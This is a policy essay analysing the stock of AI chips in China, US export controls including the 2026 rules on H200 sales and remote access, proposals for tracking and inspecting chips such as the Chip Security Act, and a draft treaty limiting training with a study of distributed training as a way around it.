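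*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes Huawei's "die banks", stockpiles of finished processors waiting for assembly. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it, and the paper identifies this memory as the bottleneck. Huawei had bought large amounts of it from Samsung by the end of 2024 and later obtained more through smugglers. Epoch AI estimates that what remained could supply about 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026, out of a total Huawei output of 1.5 million chips, and models the stockpile as used up by the end of the year. A count of installed chips misses such a stockpile, although parts that entered China years ago are still being made into new chips.

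How much buyers can stockpile before a ban depends on how fast the seller can produce chips, so orders can come too late. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips in the first three months of 2025, when many people expected a ban. The US government began requiring licenses to export them to China in April. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter that ended that month, and said that it could not ship another $2.5 billion. Much of the $16 billion probably never arrived. Even so, China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s by then, according to Epoch AI.

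### Three ways for a chip to age

A chip can break, become too expensive to run compared with newer ones, or become too weak to train leading models, and these happen at very different speeds.

Few AI chips break each year. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models (2024) covers 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, during which faulty chips caused 148 interruptions and their memory another 72. If each interruption had destroyed a chip, the failure rate would be about 9% a year. The real rate was probably lower, since engineers can often fix such faults by resetting or repairing the chip. Smuggled chips may not last as long because Nvidia does not service them, and it is unclear how well other engineers can. Epoch AI calls chip lifetimes "a matter of controversy" but thinks that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service.

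Companies' accounts are another source of evidence, though they record only how long companies expect their servers to last. In January 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. That month Meta raised its assumption to five and a half years.

Running cost is the reason most owners would replace a working chip. An A100 draws 400 watts and an H100 draws 700, but the A100 does less than a third as much arithmetic, so it uses about 1.8 times as much electricity per calculation. The gap is widening. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. A company whose data center has a fixed power supply could therefore do much more computing by replacing its old chips.

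This only matters if the company can buy new chips. A ban makes old chips worth keeping for longer, as in Stavins's model of old machinery. Scarcity already has this effect without a ban. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of a data center that xAI opened in 2024 and part of a newer one, according to Epoch AI. A chip that an American company scraps after five years could easily run for eight in China.

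Chips become inadequate for training leading models sooner than for other uses. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, although there is little data on the leading private models since early 2025. At that rate, if a cluster can complete a leading training run in three months, next year's leading run would take it 12 to 15 months, and the following year's would take it four to six years. The cluster can still train a model as large as the one it trained before, and better software lets it do more.

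### How long a stop would take to bite

Suppose China had stopped receiving chips from every source, including its own factories, at the end of 2025, when it would have had 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The table applies retirement rates of 9%, the highest that Meta's failures could imply, and 20%, the rate in the earlier example. The last column assumes the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year.

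| Years after the stop | Stock, d = 9% | Stock, d = 20% | Share of world stock, d = 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 million | 1.80 million | 9% |
| 1 | 1.64 million | 1.44 million | 3.2% |
| 2 | 1.49 million | 1.15 million | 1.1% |
| 3 | 1.36 million | 0.92 million | 0.4% |

China would fall behind in the largest training runs within one or two years, and its share of the world's computing power would drop by almost two-thirds in the first year. Its stock of chips would shrink more slowly, taking more than seven years to halve at a loss of 9% a year, which is a likelier rate than 20% if owners cannot buy replacements. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, so China would keep that ability for at least two years and probably for six.

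However, export controls cannot stop China's own factories from making chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output but almost half of the AI computing power in China at the start of the year. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. One percent of Nvidia's 2026 output is 230,000 H100-equivalents, while a 9% retirement rate would remove about 160,000 from China's stock in the first year. So even a perfectly enforced ban on foreign chips and parts would probably leave China's stock about level.

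## Export controls: from the sale of chips to the use of installed ones

Even if the stock of chips inside China stayed level, Chinese companies could get more computing power by renting chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimated that they were using about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad at the end of 2025, more than half as much as the total inside China. Until 19 November 2026, US export rules barely restricted this. The rules applied when a chip went to a new country or a new owner, and a company in Beijing can rent a chip in Malaysia without moving or buying it.

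The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has power over exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country that give an item a new user or a new purpose. These are all events, so to control a chip that is already installed, BIS has to find an event that involves it or threaten to withhold something its owner wants, and it has done both.

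### From types of chip to numbers of chips

In October 2022 BIS began to require licenses for sending China any chip that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this workaround from 17 November 2023 by removing connection speed from the test. Since then the main measure has been a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The tightest controls start at a TPP of 4,800. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

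The 2023 rules also covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Since then, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia has needed a license to buy an H100, but the rules did not limit how many it could rent.

These controls depended on the type of chip and who received it. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, also limited how many chips a country could have. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, days before leaving office. Buyers in 18 close allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could mostly keep buying as before, and the strict rules for China did not change. Nearly every other country was limited to a "cumulative maximum installed base" of 790 million TPP through the end of 2027.

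That is about 50,000 H100s, or 0.25% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The conversion matches the rule's limit for certain approved companies, which could have 1,582,500,000 TPP per country by the end of 2025, or exactly 100,000 chips at 15,825 TPP each. Governments that gave the United States security assurances could get up to twice the normal national cap.

In the stock equation, the earlier rules acted on F, the new arrivals, while this one capped S. BIS planned to enforce the cap through licenses. It would add up the chips it had allowed into a country, subtract any that had failed or left, and refuse further applications once the total reached the cap. A country at its cap that lost 9% of its chips to failure each year could have imported 4,500 replacements annually. Owners would have had a reason to exaggerate failures, since every chip they reported dead would have made room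 for a new one.

The cap also did not apply to chips already in a country, because only exports after the rule took effect counted toward it. Small orders did not count either. A buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, so thirty buyers could have brought more chips into a country in one year than the cap allowed in three.

The limits on large cloud companies were closer to a pure stock rule. An American company could apply for a single approval to build data centers almost anywhere outside China and other countries under US arms embargoes. In return, it had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than 25% outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one country there. These shares were calculated from all the AI computing power the company and its affiliates owned, including chips they already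 had. A company with 2 million H100-equivalents could have had 140,000 in Malaysia. If it had doubled its computing power both at home and abroad, its limit there would have doubled too, so the rule restrained relocation much more than growth.

BIS never enforced any of this. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it would drop the rule, after protests from industry and US allies.

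### H200s for China

The next big change loosened the controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review, from 15 January 2026, of applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and similar chips, which BIS had previously presumed it would refuse. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has faster memory. Exporters must show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment.

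The rule also caps volume. For each chip model, the total processing power sent to China may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received since the model went on sale. Like the Diffusion Rule's caps, this cap limits a running total, but the limit rises whenever US customers buy more of the same chip. It probably rises slowly now, because those customers have largely moved on to newer models.

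*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the think tank IAPS, estimates the cap at about 890,000 chips, based on US sales of a little under two million H200s and comparable AMD chips. IAPS concludes that this many would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline of at most 350,000 H100-equivalents, which cannot be China's whole stock. ChinaTalk estimated that 1.8 million were inside the country at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to produce 880,000 in 2026. The 250% probably compares the H200s with a low forecast of what China will add in one year.

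Adding 890,000 H200s would increase the stock by about 49%, and a full million would increase it by 56%. That is still nearly twice the computing power China had legally bought from abroad by the end of 2025. The gain for inference would be larger because of the H200's memory. The effect would also depend on who got the chips. IAPS calculates that 280,000 H200s would put DeepSeek level with Colossus 2, xAI's largest data center, as it stood in March 2026.

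Some conditions in the rule concern use after delivery. Exporters have to name any remote users in China and several other countries, and buyers have to screen their customers to keep out military users. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on models trained on them to anyone not named in the license application. IAPS considers these duties nearly impossible to verify once chips are in China.

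For months, hardly any H200s arrived in China. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). His statement also covered Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Those roughly 20,000 chips added about 1% to China's stock.

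China's government was part of the reason, because it was also approving imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US licenses are thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these have to stay outside the mainland. In practice they have to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware).

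By mid-November an estimated 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). At 700 watts each they would need 420 megawatts before cooling. The estimate is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony only four months earlier, so it may be much too high. But even half that number would add about a sixth to China's stock as soon as Beijing let the chips in. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the approved chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), but this does not affect any chips already in Hong Kong.

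The January rule also left an odd gap between buying and renting chips. A Chinese company could apply for a license to install H200s in Shanghai, but BIS still presumed it would deny a license for the same company's data center in Singapore. The company could, however, rent chips in Singapore from another company without a license.

### Renting chips abroad

Renting was legal because BIS did not consider it an export. The agency concluded in a 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, that its rules did not cover the sale of computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Diffusion Rule would have restricted some rentals for training advanced models, but BIS did not enforce it.

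BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November 2026 while BIS was still collecting comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, which is unusual for an export rule. The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent, and those from Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly likely, so sellers can't protect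 themselves by not asking. BIS decides on applications case by case.

A large amount means more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s at 15,825 TPP each. DeepSeek's V3 needed 2.788 million GPU hours, so 760 chips as fast as the ones DeepSeek used would have taken about five months to train it. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, would take 760 H100s more than a year at 40% of their peak speed. The limit is therefore well below what the largest training runs need, but it allows many smaller models and a fair amount of inference.

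The limit applies to each data center, or to a group of data centers that share work over a network as a single system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers. Small, separate sites might keep some customers below the limit. Moving everything this way would be hard, because spreading 1.03 million H100-equivalents across sites of 760 would take about 1,360 data centers that don't share work over a network.

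The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because BIS does not consider them the same kind of security threat. The exemption could be hard to enforce because a company could use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night, and the data center's owner might not be able to tell the difference.

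The rule applies differently depending on when a data center started serving Chinese companies.

| Situation of the chips | Duty under section 744.24 | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet shipped, and going to a data center that will serve Chinese companies above the limit | License before shipping | Shipment |
| Installed and serving other customers, until the data center decides to serve Chinese companies above the limit | License before the change | Change of use |
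| Installed, and serving Chinese companies above the limit before 19 November 2026 | License by 17 February 2027 to continue | Continuing the service |
| Installed, and serving Chinese companies below the limit | None | None |

The second row relies on the broad meaning of a transfer. Suppose a chip has been in Malaysia since 2024 and its owner starts renting it to a Chinese company. BIS counts this change of use as a transfer even though the chip has not moved, and even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase from the United States. This is still a flow rule, because a change of use is an event. The event can be hard to notice. A data center that already rents 700 H100s to Chinese customers would cross the limit by signing one more contract for 100.

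There is no such event in the third row. The data center simply carries on as before, so the duty is a stock rule.

### Future chips as leverage

A data center that is already over the limit and does not get a license within the 90 days will "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening the owner's future chip purchases because it cannot easily take away chips already owned.

This threat is stronger the faster the owner wants to grow. Suppose a data center company has 10,000 chips, rents 3,000 of them to Chinese customers and plans to grow 2.6-fold in a year, as fast as the world's stock. It needs at least 16,000 new chips, and keeping the Chinese customers would put all of them at risk. If it drops those customers, it loses the income from 3,000 chips only until it finds someone else to rent them, which should not take long while chips are scarce, so nearly any company in that position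 would comply.

The threat is much weaker against a company that has 10,000 chips, rents all of them to one Chinese customer on a long contract and has no plans to expand, because it can run the chips until they wear out. Its owners might also set up a new company to buy more, although BIS requires exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The threat has almost no effect on a data center in China, which already cannot buy most of these chips legally.

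BIS could also put pressure on governments. It plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with measures such as import restrictions and new license requirements. Under another part of the rule, exporters already need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be passed on illegally. American companies there are exempt if monthly reports are filed (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This exemption does not cover section 744.24, so an American cloud company still needs a license to rent more than 760 H100s to Chinese customers from a data center in Malaysia.

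It is less clear whether the existing rentals were legal. The rule makes assertions about the legal status of past deployments that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". One ground for contesting them is BIS's own 2009 opinion. If providing computing power was not an export, a data center that bought its chips legally and rented them to a Chinese company did nothing wrong.

The other side can point to the 2023 rules. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, May 2026) confirms that since November 2023 exporters have needed a license for chips that are "for" companies based in China, wherever the chips go. A lot of money probably depends on whether chips count as "for" a Chinese company when a Malaysian company bought them only because the Chinese company had agreed to rent them all.

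The legality of the original shipment to Malaysia matters because General Prohibition Ten of the export regulations bars people from using, storing or servicing an item if they know that someone broke the export rules in supplying it. This rule, which applies to items already supplied, has existed for decades and was the basis for the 2025 warning about Huawei's Ascend chips. If the shipment needed a license and did not have one, anyone who knows this and keeps using the chips breaks the law every day, without any new sale or change of use. If the shipment was legal, BIS has power only over future chips.

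In May, BIS told genuine data center operators that its guidance did not, "until further notice", require them to stop using or servicing the chips they already had. This exempted existing chips, but the agency could withdraw the exemption at any time. The November rule goes further for data centers above the limit, but it is too early to know how they will respond because the 90 days have not yet run out.

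### Have the controls worked?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called the chip controls "a failure" in May 2025, arguing that they had shut American companies out of much of the Chinese market and pushed China to develop its own chips faster. Supporters reply that controls take time to work because the chips China had already bought keep running, but that the gap in computing power widens as everyone else buys more. They can quote Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

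The controls are slow to take effect more because of gaps in the rules than because of how long chips last. Most of the world's AI chips are less than two years old, so a complete ban would have a visible effect quickly. But the rules left a series of gaps, and each let through more computing power than the last. The H20 gave China more computing power than the A800 and H800 had, and renting chips abroad, which BIS did not restrict until November 2026, provided more than twice as much as all three chips combined.

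Nvidia told investors in late 2023 that China and a few other restricted countries had been bringing in 20% to 25% of its data center revenue. If China had kept a fifth of the world's AI computing power, it would have had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, rather than the 1.8 million it had. At 2.6-fold annual growth, that shortfall amounts to a delay of about ten months. Including chips abroad, Chinese companies had 2.8 million, which cuts the delay to between four and five months. On these rough numbers, renting abroad made up for about half of the computing power that China lost to the controls.

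The gap probably widened in 2026. The table adds one source at a time to the chips inside China. It assumes that 9% of the old chips retire, that the world's stock reaches 52 million and that smugglers take 3% of the world's new supply, as they did in 2024 and 2025. It leaves out Chinese chip designers other than Huawei.

| Chips inside China at the end of 2026 | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock |
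|---|---|---|
| Old chips only | 1.64 million | 3.2% |
| Plus Huawei's output in 2026 | 2.52 million | 4.8% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 3.48 million | 6.7% |
| Plus the 20,000 H200s delivered by August | 3.50 million | 6.7% |
| Plus all 890,000 H200s under the cap instead | 4.37 million | 8.4% |

China's share was 9% at the end of 2025. Full H200 sales would have kept it close to that level, but with the deliveries known by August it falls by about a quarter, to 6.7%. This supports the claim that the gap widens, although the drop is partly due to Beijing, which held up many of the chips that Washington had approved. Even at 6.7%, China's stock nearly doubles during the year.

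There is also evidence for the argument about China's own industry. Chinese designers had supplied half of the computing power inside China by the end of 2025, and James reports that they now dominate the Chinese market. China's reluctance to let in H200s suggests its government is willing to go without some foreign chips to protect these companies. If so, allowing more American sales now might not slow their growth much. But many Chinese buyers still prefer Nvidia chips. In October a university paid 437,350 yuan (about $60,000) each for two H200s, EconoTimes reports, and sellers' quotes for an eight-chip H200 server had roughly tripled in a year.

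The controls have not backfired so far, because the extra Chinese production is far too small to outweigh the lost imports. A fifth of the world's new computing power in 2026 would be about 6.4 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei is expected to produce 880,000. Even if Huawei would have made no AI chips without the controls, which is very unlikely since China was subsidizing its chip industry long before 2022, its production would replace only about 14% of the lost imports.

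The argument is stronger over a longer period, because sales today pay for better factories later. To replace the lost imports, Huawei's output would have to grow about twice as fast as the world's supply for three years in a row. Epoch AI forecasts the opposite if Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made memory. Which side is right may therefore depend on Huawei's access to foreign memory, and BIS has restricted exports of the most advanced kind to China since December 2024.

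## Tracking and inspecting chips already in place

A rule on chips already in place would need an inventory of those chips and a way to check it. It would also need a new penalty for owners who never want to buy more chips, because BIS's threat to withhold future chips would not deter them.

The simplest inventory is a registry of serial numbers, owners and locations. Owners would report whenever they acquired, transferred or scrapped a chip. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed such a registry in 2023 to fight smuggling, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study by Robi Rahman. New chips are easy to register at sale, but for older chips the seller knows the first buyer and not necessarily the current owner. The big American cloud companies usually still own the chips they bought, so those would be quick to register. Smuggled chips are the hardest to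 list, although they are the ones a regulator most wants to find.

Serial number checks also depend on accurate labels. In one smuggling case, the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

### Timing a signal

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. It can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make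 it seem closer unless somebody copies the secret key, which would let another machine in Singapore answer for a chip in Shanghai.

Nvidia has built software that can track the location of its AI chips. It measures the delay in a chip's communication with Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder. It relies on the chips' confidential computing features, which protect data and let a chip prove its identity. Customers choose whether to install it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

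Location checks can be added to some chips already in use, but Rahman points out that chips without suitable firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip itself, cannot get them later. Many chips already in data centers will therefore never support them. Getting owners' consent is probably a bigger obstacle, because smugglers will not install tracking software. But if most chips in a registry respond to the checks, inspectors have a reason to investigate those that don't.

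The industry has said different things in public and in private about whether tracking chips is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing. Nvidia will now make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls*, which suggests that Foster was right. If Nvidia makes tracking a condition of buying more chips, it could also get customers to install the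 software on chips they already have.

### Inspectors and cloud companies

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a registry lists 10,000 chips at a data center and the owner has secretly moved 500 of them. An inspector who checks 60 chips at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). If only 100 are gone, the inspector needs to check about 300 for the same chance. A very large data center requires barely more checks than a medium-sized one when the same share of chips is missing.

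The inspector has to choose the chips, and owners must not have time to bring in replacements. Testing whether a chip computes is better than reading its label. But these checks verify only the chips on the list. Finding undeclared chips requires short-notice inspections of places where none have been declared. As a precedent, Rahman cites the inspections that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities from 2011, up to 18 a year.

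Even an accurate registry shows only who owns a chip, not who uses it. Cloud companies can find out who uses their chips by checking customers' identities, and the new remote-access rule gives foreign data centers a strong reason to do so. But a customer could rent small amounts from several providers under different company names, and no single provider would see the total. A regulator could add up the rentals only if every provider reported them.

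### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). In June, Huizenga offered a revised text for the annual defense bill (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). On 18 November, negotiators were still discussing whether to include the Act, and the final text was due in December (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

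Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data center chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a location check using timed signals or a periodic on-site audit. An American company could also attest that all its chips are accounted for, if it keeps continuous control of their operation, repair and disposal. Commerce could accept other methods and vary the requirement by region and company.

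The main duty applies only when a chip is exported, reexported or transferred, so it does not cover chips that stay where they are. A chip that has been in Malaysia since 2024 would be covered only if it changed hands or was put to a different use. But the Act also allows Commerce to verify the owner and location of any covered chip "that has been exported", and to keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. This would include chips exported before the Act. Commerce does not have to use this power, but Rehman argues that it should be required to, because the records could later help verify a treaty.

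Chips inside the United States are exempt, and Commerce could check almost none in China. Those two countries hold most of the world's AI chips, so the authority to verify existing chips would be useful for less than a fifth of the total. However, that share includes chips in the countries that smugglers use as routes to China.

The Act has also become weaker. The 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days, and the current one gives it a year. The March 2026 version required companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, but the June text says only that the rule "may include" this duty. Better mechanisms could take four years from enactment, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and two more to require them. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming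 can prepare for them.

The June text does not direct Commerce to require anything that would stop a chip from working, such as a kill switch. Companies that break the rules would face the usual penalties for export violations, but the Act would do little to a smuggled chip except perhaps reveal where it is. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require licenses to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect. This is close to offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a license that expires after a set time. The regulator could punish a chip's owner without finding the chip, by refusing to renew the license. Rahman notes that offline licensing also needs firmware that many existing chips lack.

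### A treaty that counts every chip

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think AI much smarter than humans could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop large-scale AI training, while existing models could stay in use.

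The draft treaty would ban groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is nearly fifty times lower than the one in the remote-access rule, and it applies to chips of any age. The table compares this limit with the treaty's limits on training, including the fine-tuning limit as Rahman reports it. The last column assumes the chips run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

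| Activity | Limit | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training that needs approval and monitoring | 10²² FLOP | 18 days |
| Fine-tuning, banned above | 10²³ FLOP | 6 months |
| Training, banned above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years |

A single legal cluster could therefore do some training that needs approval without anyone noticing, but it would take years to reach the ban, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that much, and the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk is ten times as high. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms get more out of the same computing.

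Intelligence agencies and police would have to find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The chips would then go to monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could replace some of the inspections. Under this scheme, enforcing a flow rule on training requires a stock rule on possessing chips.

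Scher and colleagues argue that old chips need tracking even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This is right for a ban on training above a fixed size. About 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and the world had 20,000 times that much computing power at the end of 2025. If 9% of the chips in place then retired each year, three-quarters would still be working after three years, though they would be a small part of the world's stock by that point. The share matters much more if the aim is to keep one country behind another, as with export controls.

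The authors also reject a voluntary registry, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

### Training on scattered chips

A limit on cluster size is useless if a developer can combine many small clusters. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, tested whether the treaty's limit of 16 H100s would prevent this.

In ordinary training, chips exchange updates constantly over very fast connections. In the newer methods, each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it alone for a number of steps, H. The sites then average their changes and start again. They also compress what they send about 150-fold, so ordinary internet connections are enough. The price is wasted computation, which Rahman models in two steps:

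C(local) = C(performed) × η

C(quality) = C(local) × χ

C(performed) is the number of operations that the chips carry out. C(local) is the amount that would have achieved the same result in one data center, and the efficiency factor η is the product of up to four losses:

- The copies drift apart between exchanges. This usually costs 2% to 10%, and more as H rises.
- Compression makes the updates less accurate, which costs about 1%.
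- Averaging many copies gives a worse update than training a single one. This is usually the largest loss, and η falls to between 0.15 and 0.90 from this alone.
- If the model is too big for one site and the sites have to share it, they lose more by compressing the data that passes between its layers.

The factor χ accounts for a separate loss caused by limited memory. A small site can hold only a fairly small model, and a huge amount of computation yields less when used on a small model than on a larger one.

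The results assume internet connections of 100 megabits per second and training runs of about two years. The GH200 in the table is an Nvidia chip that is as fast as an H100 and has more memory.

| C(local), in FLOP | Sites and chips | Hardware cost | C(quality), in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (the treaty's ban) | 2 sites of 16 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ (the EU's threshold) | 34 sites of 16 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
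| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 sites of 50 A100s | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ (California's threshold) | 4,706 sites of 16 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

In the second row, η is 0.37, so the chips perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to get the effect of 10²⁵. The model is also too small, which wastes more than a third of that effect.

The first row is the most convincing, and it is a serious problem for the treaty. The largest real run with these methods, which trained the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about half of the treaty's limit, so reaching 10²⁴ is a small step. A six-month run would need roughly four times as many machines as the table shows, but the hardware would still cost only about $6 million.

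The last row is much less certain because it is about 200 times larger than anything developers have done, and the formulas come from experiments with at most 16 copies of the model. Rahman concludes that scattered hardware can produce models as capable as current leading ones, but the last column does not really support this. Even the $3.8 billion setup only matches an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023. The penalty may be too harsh, since developers often train models for longer than the formula recommends, though rarely fifty times longer.

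Old chips are well suited to this kind of evasion. The third row uses A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, because they are cheap and plentiful and have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty A100s have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s, which keeps them under the treaty's limit, but over three times the memory. Rahman therefore proposes also limiting memory to 1,280 gigabytes per site. A developer would then need about five times as many sites to get an equally good model, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50% more.

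The study also rates ways to catch scattered training. The ratings are Rahman's judgments and not the results of tests.

| Measure | Against companies and other private groups | Against governments | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
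| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Monitoring internet traffic does little because each site needs less than 40 megabits per second, below the average American connection, and can disguise the pattern. Whistleblowers are the best option for tracking old chips because they require no new hardware, and an operation with hundreds of sites needs many staff, any of whom could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports of fraud. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules.

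### Objections

Tracking could make chips less secure, because hackers could attack the mechanism that reports a chip's location. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* made this argument against the 2025 version. The June text partly addresses the concern. It would require Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when considering stronger mechanisms, and would let the department rely on audits or attestations instead of signals. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they burdened American companies too much, though this would weaken the tracking.

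The privacy problem would be worse under the treaty. Better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold each year. To keep the same level of control, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about half of one H100 within three years, and inspectors would soon be interested in personal computers. Scher and colleagues regard monitoring those as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They would restrict research on better algorithms instead, which is a severe restriction to accept to avoid monitoring computers. They think governments could enforce it because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They acknowledge that if AI could do much of the research, the treaty would need to control inference as well as training.

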